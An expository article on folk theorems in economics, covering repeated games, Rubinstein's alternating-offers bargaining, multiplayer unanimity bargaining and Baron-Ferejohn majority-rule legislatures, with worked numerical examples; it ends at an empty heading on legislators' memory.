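# When Any Division of the Surplus Can Be an Equilibrium: Folk Theorems in Bargaining and Search Markets

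## Folk theorems, and why two-person bargaining has a single outcome

In economic theory, a folk theorem is a result showing that every feasible division of a gain is an equilibrium outcome. The name comes from the first such result, which game theorists discussed in the 1950s before anyone published it. It concerned repeated games, in which the same people face the same choice again and again. Economists later found similarly many equilibria in some models of bargaining, search and competition between contracts. They also found closely related models in which only one division is an equilibrium.

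In all of these models, some people can create a surplus worth 1 if they agree how to divide it, and they get nothing if they don't. The question is which divisions rational people can reach.

The surplus is the total gain the parties can make by agreeing or trading, compared with no agreement. A feasible split is a list of payoffs that adds up to no more than the largest possible surplus and gives each party at least what it can secure alone. If two people are dividing 1 and neither can get anything without the other's consent, the feasible splits include (0.5, 0.5), (0.99, 0.01) and (0.3, 0.3), which wastes 0.4.

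### Empty threats and real ones

In game theory, a strategy specifies a player's move after every possible history of earlier moves, including histories that would never occur if the player followed it. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. These strategies can include bluffs, which are threats that a player would not want to carry out.

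In a small example from *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), player 1 proposes how to share two indivisible units of a good. Player 2 accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Suppose player 2 plans to refuse everything except the proposal that gives player 2 both units. Player 1 can then do no better than to make that proposal, so the two plans are a Nash equilibrium. Similar plans support every other allocation. But in the first equilibrium, if player 1 proposed one unit each, player 2 would have to give up a unit to carry out the threat.

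Reinhard Selten's notion of subgame-perfect equilibrium (1965) excludes such plans. It requires the strategies to be best replies to one another after every history, so no threat is empty. In the example, player 2 must now accept any proposal that brings at least one unit. In equilibrium, either player 1 keeps both units or each player gets one. The even split is still possible only because player 2 loses nothing by refusing a proposal of zero.

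A player using a stationary strategy ignores past play and acts the same way whenever the remaining game is the same. Most folk theorems rely instead on history-dependent strategies, in which past offers and refusals can change what a player does next, because these allow players to punish. Some economists consider only stationary strategies for simplicity. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, find this hard to justify because the restriction applies to beliefs as well as behaviour. Suppose player 1's strategy is to offer 50:50, but player 1 has demanded 60:40 in every round so far. Under stationarity, player 2 must still expect 50:50 in the next round.

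Players discount future payoffs by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is the value today of one unit received next period. Patient players have a δ near 1. A player's continuation payoff is what that player expects to get from the rest of the game if it continues.

### The folk theorem for repeated games

In a repeated game the players face the same one-period game, the stage game, in every period without end, and they see what everyone did before. The worst that can happen to a player in the long run depends on the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. Write uᵢ for player i's payoff in the stage game, aᵢ for i's action and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else. Then i's minimax payoff is

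vᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ].

No equilibrium can give player i an average payoff below the minimax payoff vᵢ, because i could get at least vᵢ by playing a best response in every period. The folk theorem is a converse. If some mixture of outcomes gives every player an average above their minimax payoff, and the players are patient enough, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields exactly those averages.

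The proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) takes only a few lines. Everyone follows a pattern of play that produces the desired average payoffs. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. The deviator gains for one period and loses in every later period, and for δ near 1 the losses outweigh the gain.

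Endless punishment may hurt the punishers too, perhaps more than it hurts the culprit, and then the threat is as empty as the one in the two-unit example. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat. After any departure, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They need no further incentive to carry this out, because each player's action is already a best reply to the others' actions. Friedman wrote explicitly only about Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that these strategies are also subgame perfect. However, the milder threat supports only payoffs that are better for everyone than those of the one-shot equilibrium.

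Osborne and Rubinstein give a stage game that shows both kinds of punishment. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D | Player 2 plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays E** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Without E, this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players do well at (C, C), but each would rather play D, and (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium. The minimax payoff is 0, because 0 is the most a player can get when the opponent chooses E.

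Under Friedman's threat, both players play C, and after any departure both play D forever. A player who departs gains 1 today (7 instead of 6) and loses 5 in every later period (1 instead of 6). Departing brings no net gain if 1 ≤ 5δ/(1−δ), which means δ ≥ 1/6.

The same threat can support an unequal division. Suppose the players alternate between (C, C) and (D, C), so that player 1 receives 6, 7, 6, 7, ... and player 2 receives 6, 0, 6, 0, .... Their long-run averages are 6.5 and 3. Player 2 is most tempted to deviate in a (C, C) period, when playing D would bring 7 immediately and 1 in every later period. At δ = 1/2, deviating and complying are both worth 8 to player 2, so the arrangement is an equilibrium for any δ of 1/2 or more. Divisions that are worse for player 2 can also be equilibria, but they require more patience.

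Friedman's threat stops working when player 2's average payoff falls below 1. Suppose the players play eleven periods of (D, C) for each period of (C, C), which gives player 2 an average of 0.5. Switching to (D, D) would then reward player 2. Fudenberg and Maskin support such payoffs with a harsher but temporary punishment. After a deviation, the players minimax each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original pattern. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it.

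This is easiest to check at (C, C), where one period of (E, E) is enough punishment. A player who departs from C gains 1 now and loses 7 next period (−1 instead of 6), so deviating is not profitable if δ ≥ 1/7. During the punishment, a player who refuses to play E also gains 1 now, getting 0 instead of −1, but causes another round of (E, E) and so loses 7 next period. The condition is again δ ≥ 1/7, and when it holds, the players carry out the punishment because that is the quickest way back to (C, C).

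With two players, this method works for every payoff list above the minimax payoffs, given enough patience. With three or more it can fail, because there may be no set of actions that minimaxes everyone at once. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by rewarding the punishers. Once the punishment is over, play moves to a pattern that gives each punisher slightly more than that player would have received at this stage if they had been the one punished. This requires that players' payoffs can vary independently, so the set of feasible payoffs above the minimax point must have as many dimensions as there are players, a condition known as full dimensionality.

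Their counterexample shows that the theorem can fail without the condition. Three players each pick one of two options, and all three receive 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the minimax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, for any δ below 1. Whatever probabilities the players use, at least two of them choose the same option with probability at least 1/2, and the third can pick that option and receive 1 at least a quarter of the time. Since all three always receive the same payoff, rewarding the punishers also rewards the player they punish.

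It also matters that the game has no known last period. If the stage game has a single Nash equilibrium and everyone knows which period is last, the players must play that equilibrium in the last period whatever has happened before. The threat of later punishment therefore cannot influence play in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that the only subgame-perfect equilibrium repeats the one-shot equilibrium in every period.

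### Rubinstein's two-person game

Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that a precise description of the bargaining procedure can be enough to determine the outcome of a two-person bargain. Economists had long tended to think that the facts about such a bargain could not determine its outcome, and that the rest depended on "bargaining ability".

Two players are dividing a surplus of 1. Player 1 proposes a division. If player 2 accepts, the game ends and the players take their shares. If player 2 refuses, a period passes and player 2 proposes a division. The players keep taking turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Shares lose value at the rate δ for every period of delay, and a player who never reaches an agreement gets 0.

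Every split is a Nash equilibrium outcome of this game. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives strategies that support any chosen division. Both players propose that division in every round, and each accepts an offer only if it gives them at least their share of it. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

But the threats behind these plans are not credible. Suppose δ = 0.9, the fixed division is (0.5, 0.5), and player 1 offers only 0.48. The plan tells player 2 to refuse and get 0.5 one period later, but that is worth only 0.45 today, so player 2 does better to accept 0.48. This rules out one pair of strategies, but not yet a history-dependent pair that supports the same split by rewarding players for refusing low offers and penalizing them for making such offers.

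The proof of uniqueness covers all such strategies at once. This version simplifies Avner Shaked and John Sutton's proof by using the same δ for both players. Let M be the highest payoff that the first proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the lowest. Since the two players are equally patient and the game after a refusal has the same form as the game at the start, the same M and m apply whichever player is proposing.

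A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets at most M, which is worth δM today. So the responder accepts any offer above δM, and the proposer can be sure of getting practically 1 − δM. Hence

m ≥ 1 − δM.

A responder who refuses also gets at least m next period, worth δm today. No equilibrium can therefore give the responder less than δm, and since the two payoffs add up to at most 1,

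M ≤ 1 − δm.

Putting the first inequality into the second gives M ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δM), or M(1 − δ²) ≤ 1 − δ, and so M ≤ 1/(1+δ). Putting this back into the first inequality gives m ≥ 1 − δ/(1+δ) = 1/(1+δ). The lowest payoff is at least as large as the highest, so they are equal. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium the first proposer gets 1/(1+δ). The responder can secure δ/(1+δ) by refusing, and the two amounts add up to 1, so none of the surplus is lost to delay and the players agree immediately.

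Such an equilibrium exists. Each player always demands 1/(1+δ) when proposing and accepts any offer of at least δ/(1+δ) when responding. A responder who refused δ/(1+δ) would get 1/(1+δ) one period later, which is worth δ/(1+δ) today, so refusing brings no gain. These strategies are stationary, although the proof did not restrict the players to stationary strategies.

At δ = 0.9 the first proposer gets 1/1.9, about 0.526, and the other player gets about 0.474. History-dependent threats cannot change this. Suppose player 1 got 0.95 in some equilibrium. Player 2 would then be accepting at most 0.05, so player 2 must expect no more than 0.05/0.9, about 0.056, from refusing and proposing in the second round. But in that round player 2 could offer player 1 slightly more than the discounted value of what player 1 expects in the third round, and keep the rest. The rest could be as small as 0.056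 only if player 1 expected about 1.05 in the third round, which is more than there is to divide.

A smaller share takes more steps to rule out. For player 1 to get 0.6 at the start, player 1 must expect at least 0.617 two rounds later and 0.639 two rounds after that. After nine such steps, the required amount exceeds 1, which is the whole surplus. The required amount stays constant only if the starting share is 0.526.

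The advantage of going first shrinks as the players become more patient, and at δ = 0.99 the first proposer gets about 0.503 of the surplus. Differences in patience affect the split far more. If the discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂, player 1 gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) as first proposer. This share is 0.714 when δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, and 0.357 when the two values are swapped.

### Why the repeated-game theorem does not carry over

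Rubinstein's game resembles a repeated game. The players take turns making offers until they agree, and either can hold the other's payoff to 0 by refusing every offer and demanding the whole surplus. If the folk theorem applied, every split that gave both players a positive share would be a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome for patient players.

The folk theorem does not apply to two-person bargaining, because bargaining ends at agreement. No stage game gives the players a payoff every period, so there is no stream of future payoffs to reduce. In a repeated game, player 1 could punish player 2 next period for accepting the 0.48 that player 2 was supposed to refuse, but here acceptance ends the game. The only reward for refusing a low offer is a better agreement later, and the proof shows how little of that reward the players can credibly promise each other. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect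 Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, restored a stage game by letting the players' actions during disagreement determine what they earn until they agree, and found that there can again be many equilibria.

Greater patience made more divisions possible in the repeated game above, but in two-person bargaining over a perfectly divisible surplus, any discounting, however slight, leaves only one. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that without discounting, every split is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome of a game in which only player 1 makes proposals. Player 2 can hold out for any share because the same offer will come back next period at full value. In one equilibrium, the players never agree. Player 1 keeps demanding the whole surplus because player 2 would take any softer offer as a sign of weakness and hold out for everything. With discounting, player 1 gets the whole surplus immediately in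 the same game, even if player 2's discount factor is very close to 1.

The uniqueness result also assumes that the players can divide the surplus as finely as they like. Binmore and colleagues note that if a dollar can be divided only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division of it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. A proposer who lowers an offer must lower it by at least one cent, while waiting a period costs the responder less than a cent, so the responder's threat to refuse is credible. They judge that people usually divide money more finely than they measure their impatience, in which case the outcome is still unique. That seems reasonable for large sums and slow negotiations, but less so for small sums and rapid offers.

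Whether the outcome is unique also depends on the form of the waiting cost. If both players lose the same fixed amount c per period, every division that gives player 1 at least c is an equilibrium outcome, and for c up to 1/3 some equilibria involve delay. If the costs differ, there is again a single outcome, in which player 1, who proposes first, takes everything if player 1's cost is lower. Ray shows that with three players, uniqueness fails even under ordinary discounting.

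### Equilibrium, fairness and likelihood

When a folk theorem holds, "any split is an equilibrium" means that for each split there are plans that no player would want to depart from. A division of 0.99 to 0.01 can be stable in this sense and still be unjust. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be, or to what deal would be best for society.

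A folk theorem also doesn't imply that any given split is likely. It assigns no probabilities to the equilibria, so people could still choose the same one nearly every time. Even a unique equilibrium may predict behavior poorly. If player 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal for dividing a perfectly divisible sum, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives player 1 everything. Osborne and Rubinstein asked 19,000 students from around the world to imagine dividing $100 with another person. About half proposed $50 each, and only about 11% offered the other person $0 or $1. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this less to the equilibrium concept than to the assumption that people care only about their own money. Many people like an equal division or find a low offer insulting, and when the payoffs include such feelings, the proposer may get much less than the whole sum in a subgame-perfect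 equilibrium.

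## Bargaining that needs everyone's consent

Adding a third player to Rubinstein's game restores the folk theorem. Suppose three or more players are dividing a surplus of 1. Player 1 proposes a division and the others respond in turn, each hearing the earlier answers. If all of them accept, the game ends and they take their shares. If anyone refuses, the next player in rotation makes a proposal one period later. All players have the same discount factor δ, and they get nothing if they never agree. Siblings who must all sign before they can sell an inherited house are in roughly this position.

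If players use stationary strategies, adding a third player changes little. Binmore and colleagues report that the only stationary equilibrium divides the surplus in the proportions 1 : δ : δ² and so on, in the order in which players are due to propose. With three players and δ = 0.6, the shares are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18. Ray derives the stationary split under two other rules. If the first player to refuse makes the next proposal, the proposer gets 1/(1 + (n−1)δ) and each responder gets δ/(1 + (n−1)δ), or about 0.45 and 0.27 in the same example. If each new proposer is chosen at random, a responder gets only δ/n, or 0.2, because a player who refuses may not get to propose next. Under all three rules, the split approaches equality as δ approaches 1.

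If δ is at least 1/(n−1), history-dependent strategies can support any division of the surplus among n players as the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which they agree at once. Shaked found that the two-person uniqueness result fails for three players but never published this. Carvalho (2013), in *Perfect Equilibria in Replies in Multiplayer Bargaining*, credits the first proof to María Herrero's 1985 doctoral thesis.

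### Rewarding the player who refuses

For any division x, the equilibrium starts with everyone expecting x, and its strategies depend only on which division the players currently expect. With three players, there are four possible expectations: x itself and the three divisions that each give one player everything. Binmore and colleagues call these shared expectations "states of mind".

1. Whoever has the turn proposes the division that everyone expects. A responder accepts any offer worth at least δ times the share that he or she expects.
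2. If a proposer asks for more than his or her expected share, expectations change before anyone responds. The players look for a responder whose share in the new proposal is below 1/(n−1), and they now expect that responder to get the whole surplus.
3. That responder refuses. In the next period the new proposer offers him or her everything, and the others accept.
4. If a proposer departs from this punishment by asking for more than nothing, step 2 applies again, with that proposer as the new offender.

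There is always a responder who fits step 2. A proposer who asks for more than an expected share, even an expected share of zero, keeps something. That leaves less than 1 for the n−1 responders, so at least one of them must get less than 1/(n−1). This responder can refuse and receive the whole surplus one period later, which is worth δ today. Refusing is therefore the better choice if

δ ≥ 1/(n−1).

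The punishment also has to be credible. Under rotating proposals, the next proposer may be someone other than the player who refused, and must then give everything away. This proposer gains nothing by asking for a share, because that would set off step 2 again and still leave them with zero. The players who are due to receive nothing have no reason to reject the proposal, since the same one would be made again in the next period.

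Ray builds the punishment for the rule that the first player to refuse a proposal makes the next one. To punish an improper proposal, a player refuses it and then claims the whole surplus. A player could also refuse a proper proposal to make the same claim, but in Ray's strategies the others treat that claim as a new offence. One of them refuses it, and the player who made it gets nothing.

Consider three players with δ = 0.6 and the division (0, 0, 1), which gives player 3 everything. Player 1 has to open the game by proposing to get nothing, and can't gain by proposing something else. Suppose player 1 proposes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) instead. Everyone then expects player 2, rather than player 3, to get everything in the next period, which is worth 0.6 to player 2 today. Player 2 therefore refuses the 0.4 and proposes (0, 1, 0) in the next period.

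Player 3 was about to receive the whole surplus a period ago and now accepts nothing. If player 3 refused, player 3 would propose next, but the others would still expect (0, 1, 0). If player 3 then proposed (0, 0.3, 0.7), player 1 would refuse and collect everything one period later. Player 1 gains nothing from the original deviation, because player 1 gets zero with or without it.

A better offer would not have helped player 1. To rule out a refusal, player 1 would need to give players 2 and 3 at least 0.6 each, and there is only 1 to divide.

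A tiny deviation has the same effect as a large one. If player 1 had asked for 0.001 and left 0.999 to player 3, player 2 would still have refused and taken everything. Requiring players' expectations about the future to vary continuously excludes such jumps, and Binmore and colleagues mention Binmore's 1986 result that only the stationary split then remains. This restriction seems natural for small slips or misheard offers, but less so when players regard any departure from an understanding as a breach of it.

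### Why it takes three, and what happens with less patience

With two players, the threshold 1/(n−1) equals 1, so no discount factor below 1 reaches it. As in Rubinstein's game, the proposer can always get the only responder to accept by offering slightly more than δ.

With more than one responder, the proposer has to satisfy all of them. Only one can receive the whole surplus in the next period, but the players choose which one after seeing the proposal, and they choose someone it offers too little. The proposer must therefore offer each responder δ, as if that responder were going to receive everything, for a total of (n−1)δ. If this total exceeds 1, no proposal can succeed against the threat. Each extra player adds another δ to the total, so the threat works with less patience in larger groups. The threshold for δ is 0.5 for three players, 0.25 for five and 0.1 for eleven.

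Below the threshold, the game has a single outcome again, and the method that settled the two-person game shows why. Take three players and δ below 1/2. Let M₁ and m₁ be the highest and lowest payoffs that the current proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and let M₂ and m₂ be the same for the player who is due to propose next. If a proposal fails, the next proposer can get at most M₁ in the following period, and the third player at most M₂. The current proposer can win both of them over by offering slightly more than δM₁ and δM₂, which together come to less than 1. Hence

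m₁ ≥ 1 − δM₁ − δM₂.

The two responders can also secure δm₁ and δm₂ by refusing, so

M₁ ≤ 1 − δm₁ − δm₂.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

M₁ − m₁ ≤ δ[(M₁ − m₁) + (M₂ − m₂)].

The same bound holds for M₂ − m₂. The player who proposes next can secure δm₁ by refusing, and can get at most what remains after the proposer takes m₁ and the third player takes δm₂. Adding the two bounds shows that the total gap between the highest and lowest payoffs is at most 2δ times itself. Since 2δ is below 1, the gap must be zero. The only outcome is therefore the stationary one, which divides the surplus in the proportions 1 : δ : δ². The same steps work for n players whenever (n−1)δ is below 1.

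The set of equilibrium divisions therefore expands abruptly as players become more patient. At δ = 0.4, three players must divide the surplus into about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, but at δ = 0.5 any division can be an equilibrium.

Baliga and Serrano (1995), in *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information*, found a similar pattern in a variant where each responder learns only his or her own share before answering. There are many equilibrium agreements when players are patient but only one when they are impatient. The players can't identify which responder a proposal leaves short, so Baliga and Serrano's strategies have each responder reject any offer that reduces his or her own share.

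### When everyone votes at once

The uniqueness argument for impatient players depends on responders answering in turn. If the first accepts, the second knows that accepting will complete the deal. When they vote simultaneously, neither knows this, and Hans Haller noted in 1986 that every division is then an equilibrium outcome for any δ between 0 and 1. Penso and Maßberg (2013) set this result as a homework exercise in *Mathematics of Games*.

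Haller's strategies are simpler than Herrero's. The players expect some division x, and the responders vote for x and against everything else, however generous. After any other proposal, the players expect the whole surplus to go to whoever proposes next.

Suppose δ = 0.1, the division is (0, 0, 1), and player 1 again proposes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Both responders vote no. Player 2 then receives the whole surplus a period later, worth 0.1 today, and player 3 receives nothing. Both would have preferred 0.4. But one refusal blocks the proposal, and each expects the other to vote no, so neither can gain by switching to yes. If they voted in turn, player 3 would accept 0.4 once player 2 had accepted. Player 2 would foresee this and also accept, and player 1's deviation would succeed.

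Simultaneous voting also allows delays long enough to waste nearly all of the surplus. Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, gives strategies under which the players agree on any chosen division in any chosen period. Before that period, each proposer makes a token proposal and the responders reject it. A proposer who tries to settle early gets nothing, because the whole surplus then goes to the next proposer. With δ = 0.9, waiting until the tenth period wastes about 61% of the surplus.

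In another of Carvalho's equilibria, the players never agree. Each proposer demands everything, and each responder votes only for a proposal that gives that responder everything. Two responders can't both receive the whole surplus, so at least one of them always votes no, and the other's vote makes no difference. Ray points out that inefficient outcomes can also be supported without simultaneous voting, because the punishments in the sequential version leave any deviator with nothing.

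### The objection that these votes are irrational

Player 3 in the last example votes against 0.4 and ends up with nothing. In Haller's strategies, what happens after a refusal doesn't depend on who refused. Voting yes would therefore have made no difference to player 3 if player 2 voted no, and would have brought player 3 0.4 if player 2 voted yes. Game theorists call a choice weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better, and many doubt that sensible people make such choices. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude this one because it requires only that player 3's vote be a best reply to player 2's actual vote. Carvalho regards this as an "evident weakness" of the equilibrium concept.

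Carvalho's remedy is to suppose that responders sometimes vote the wrong way by accident, an idea that goes back to Selten's 1975 proposal to test equilibria against small mistakes. In Carvalho's version, called perfect equilibrium in replies, only votes can go wrong, each with a small probability. Strategies pass the test if they are the limit of strategies that remain best replies as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero.

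Both classic constructions fail if players sometimes vote yes by mistake. Under Haller's strategies, player 3 should then vote for 0.4, because player 2 might accidentally vote yes. Herrero's strategies require a proposer to offer everything to someone else during a punishment. The proposer does better to ask for a share, since there is a tiny chance that both responders accept by mistake, and following the strategy gives the proposer zero for certain.

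More elaborate strategies do pass, and they again support every division. Carvalho's new construction for three players adds rewards for those who keep to the plan. Anyone who departs from the plan expects nothing in the next period. If only one player kept to it, that player expects the whole surplus. If two did, the one who will propose sooner expects 2/3 and the other expects 1/3.

These rewards give players a reason to accept zero. Suppose player 3 proposes (0, 1, 0) as planned, and player 1 votes on it. If player 1 votes yes and player 2 votes no by mistake, players 1 and 3 have kept to the plan and player 1 is next to propose, so player 1 expects 2/3. If player 1 votes no, player 1 could still profit from somebody's later mistake, but only a period later. Voting yes is therefore slightly better for any δ below 1.

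This answers anyone who thought that allowing for mistakes would shrink the set of outcomes, but it answers the original complaint less well. The incentive to accept zero is proportional to the probability of a mistake, so it disappears as that probability goes to zero, and Carvalho acknowledges that the new strategies are still weakly dominated in the game without mistakes. Sequential voting supports the folk theorem better, at least when δ is 1/(n−1) or more. In that case, the player whose refusal defeats a deviation gains by refusing, although other players must still propose or accept zero for themselves.

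Carvalho also suggests reading all such strategies as a way to enforce a division that the players have already settled on. On that reading, the folk theorem shows that a group can hold its members to almost any prior understanding, but it doesn't explain how they reached that understanding.

### Letting satisfied players leave

Since the 1980s, economists have looked for bargaining procedures that lead to a single outcome when there are more than two players. *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining* (Okbay, 2012) lists more than a dozen attempts, including random choice of the proposer, simultaneous offers and charges for refusing. Some drop the need for unanimity, as in majority voting, and others limit how much of the past the players can remember or use.

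The most instructive change is to let players leave with what they have accepted. In the game with δ = 0.6, player 2's refusal of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) also cancels player 3's 0.4, so the whole surplus becomes available as a reward for refusing. Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, instead studied a procedure in which a responder who accepts takes the share and leaves, and the remaining players keep bargaining over the rest.

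The promise to player 2 then no longer holds. Player 3, who would get nothing in the next period, accepts the 0.4 and leaves. If player 2 refuses, players 1 and 2 divide the remaining 0.6 in a two-person game that has a single outcome. Player 2 proposes first and gets 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, which is worth 0.225 today. Player 2 is better off accepting 0.4, so player 1's deviation succeeds.

Player 1 can in fact keep more than 0.2. Suppose player 1 offers a share s to each responder, and one of them has accepted. If the other refuses, a surplus of 1 − s remains, and the refuser gets (1 − s)/(1 + δ) of it one period later. Accepting is at least as good if

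s ≥ δ(1 − s)/(1 + δ), which means s ≥ δ/(1 + 2δ).

At δ = 0.6 each responder gets about 0.27, and player 1 keeps 0.45. Ray found the same shares for stationary strategies when the first player to refuse proposes next, but Krishna and Serrano don't have to assume stationarity.

The split is also consistent, a property Krishna and Serrano take from cooperative game theory. If player 3 leaves with 0.27 and the other two apply the two-person solution to the remaining 0.73, with player 1 proposing, they get 0.45 and 0.27, as before.

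Some deals don't allow this kind of exit. The siblings with the house can let one of them leave early only if somebody can pay that sibling before the sale, and a country can't collect its share of a treaty's benefits before the others sign. When the surplus doesn't exist until everyone agrees, one refusal still leaves everyone with nothing, and the folk theorem still applies.

Exit may also fail to produce a single outcome if the side deals are secret. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, keep the partial agreements but tell each responder only his or her own share, and find several equilibrium outcomes. A responder who doesn't know what the others have been promised can't work out how much would be left after a refusal, so the two-person calculation above no longer determines the value of refusing. The model applies, for example, to lawsuits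 in which a plaintiff negotiates separately with several defendants, each of whom may have to pay the entire damages.

Other procedures break the group's bargaining into two-person negotiations. Okbay places a 1994 model by Suchan Chae and Jeong-Ae Yang in this family, along with Krishna and Serrano's. In Suh and Wen's *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2003), n players go through n−1 two-player sessions, each played as in Rubinstein's game. One player then leaves with an agreed share, and the other goes on to meet the next player. Each proposal has only one responder, so there is no step in which the players look for a responder whom the proposal leaves short. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is unique, and its outcome converges to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains. This is an equal split when everyone values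 money in the same way.

Changing who bears the loss from a failed proposal can also make payoffs unique, even when unanimity is required and exit is forbidden. In *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021), a proposer whose offer fails drops out of the game with probability 1 − δ and gets nothing. The responders lose nothing by refusing, since the surplus doesn't shrink over time. The motivating case is the formation of a Belgian government in 2019–2020. The Flemish nationalist party N-VA had won the most votes, 16%, and had the first chance to build a coalition. The other parties found its programme unacceptable and eventually governed without it.

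Under this rule, the step in which punished players accept zero no longer works. Suppose three players expect player 1 to get everything, and player 2 proposes (1, 0, 0). With δ = 0.6, if player 3 refuses, there is a 40% chance that player 2 drops out. Player 3 would then be the proposer against player 1 alone, a position worth δ/(1+δ), or 0.375. Refusing is therefore worth at least 0.15, so player 3 will reject an offer of zero.

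Many equilibria remain, including some in which nobody ever accepts an offer, but each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. At δ = 0.6, the expected payoffs are about 0.26 for the first proposer, 0.31 for the second and 0.43 for the third. In the original game with stationary strategies, this order is reversed, and the first proposer gets the most.

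## Bargaining under majority rule

Most committees and parliaments don't require unanimity, so a proposer can ignore nearly half of the members. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a legislature that divides a fixed sum among its members' districts by majority vote. Most later work on the subject starts from this model.

An odd number of members, n, must divide a surplus of 1. In each period, a random draw selects one member to propose a division, each with probability 1/n. The members then vote in turn. If at least (n+1)/2 vote yes, the game ends and each member receives the proposed share. Otherwise, a new draw selects the next period's proposer, who may be the same member. All members have the discount factor δ, and they get nothing if they never agree.

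Suppose that the members use stationary strategies and treat each other alike. Before each draw, every member then expects 1/n, so a member will vote for any offer of at least δ/n. The proposer needs (n−1)/2 votes in addition to their own. It is cheapest to offer δ/n to exactly that many members and nothing to the rest, which leaves the proposer with

1 − δ(n−1)/(2n).

With five members and δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.64 of the surplus, two others get 0.18 each, and two get nothing. Under unanimity with random proposers, the proposer would have to give each of the other four 0.18 and would keep only 0.28. Patience also matters less under majority rule. As δ approaches 1, the proposer still keeps 0.6, whereas the stationary shares under unanimity approach equality.

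Hülya Eraslan proved in 2002 that each member's expected payoff is the same in every stationary equilibrium of this game. Celik and Karabay (2011) point out in *A Note on Equilibrium Uniqueness in the Baron-Ferejohn Model* that these equilibria can still differ in who votes with whom. All members require the same minimum share to vote yes, so the proposer doesn't care whose votes to secure.

### Leaving the offender out

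The outcome is far less certain if members can respond to past proposals and votes. Baron and Ferejohn's Proposition 2, as the class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) give it, covers legislatures with at least five members. Any division of the surplus can then be a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if δ is below 1 and

δ > (n+2)/(2(n−1)).

This requires δ above 0.875 with five members and above 0.515 with 101. The following strategies support any chosen division x.

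1. Every member proposes x when selected, and everyone votes for it. If x fails anyway, the next proposer proposes it again.
2. If a proposer asks for some other division y, a majority of the members votes it down.
3. The next proposer, whoever it is, offers a division that gives the offender nothing. It gives the members who voted against y enough to make up for the delay, and they pass it.
4. A proposer who departs from step 3 becomes the new offender, and the others apply steps 2 and 3 to that member instead.

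Step 2 is why members must be patient. Defeating a proposal takes (n+1)/2 votes, and the offender won't supply one, so (n+1)/2 of the other n−1 members must prefer to wait. The offender's best defence is to keep almost nothing and split the rest evenly, which gives each of the others nearly 1/(n−1). The (n+1)/2 members who vote no then give up about (n+1)/(2(n−1)) in total. They can share the whole surplus in the next period, which is worth δ today, so they can all gain by voting no if δ is at least (n+1)/(2(n−1)).

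This threshold is 0.75 with five members and 0.51 with 101, slightly below the figures in Proposition 2. The published condition is therefore sufficient, but the strategies also work when members are slightly less patient than it requires.

Suppose five members with δ = 0.9 all expect member 5 to get everything. Member 1, the first proposer, instead proposes the stationary division, which gives 0.64 to member 1, 0.18 each to members 2 and 3, and nothing to members 4 and 5. Members 2, 4 and 5 vote no because each expects a third of the surplus in the next period, worth 0.3 today. Member 3 would prefer the 0.18 but can't save the proposal. A more generous proposal would also fail. Even if member 1 offered just under 0.25 to each of the others, three of them would still prefer 0.3.

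Under majority rule, the threshold falls only to 1/2 as the group grows, because more than half of the members must share the reward for refusing. Under unanimity, it falls towards zero, and with 101 members a δ of 0.01 would be enough.

With three members, the punishment doesn't deter every deviation. The proposer needs only one more vote and, as in two-person bargaining, can always get it by offering slightly more than δ. This leaves the first proposer almost 1 − δ, so no equilibrium gives that member less than 1 − δ, which is 0.1 when δ = 0.9.

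This guarantee shrinks as the members become more patient. Li (2014), in *Multiplicity of Equilibrium Payoffs in Three-Player Baron-Ferejohn Model*, shows that the set of equilibrium payoffs grows towards the whole feasible set as patience increases, and that there are also many equilibria when responders see only their own offers. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2018), in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining*, find that for every division that gives all three members something, there is some discount factor at which a proposer offers it and the others accept. They also construct equilibria in which the members are certain to delay agreement, and this delay can be arbitrarily long.

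### Do legislators remember?

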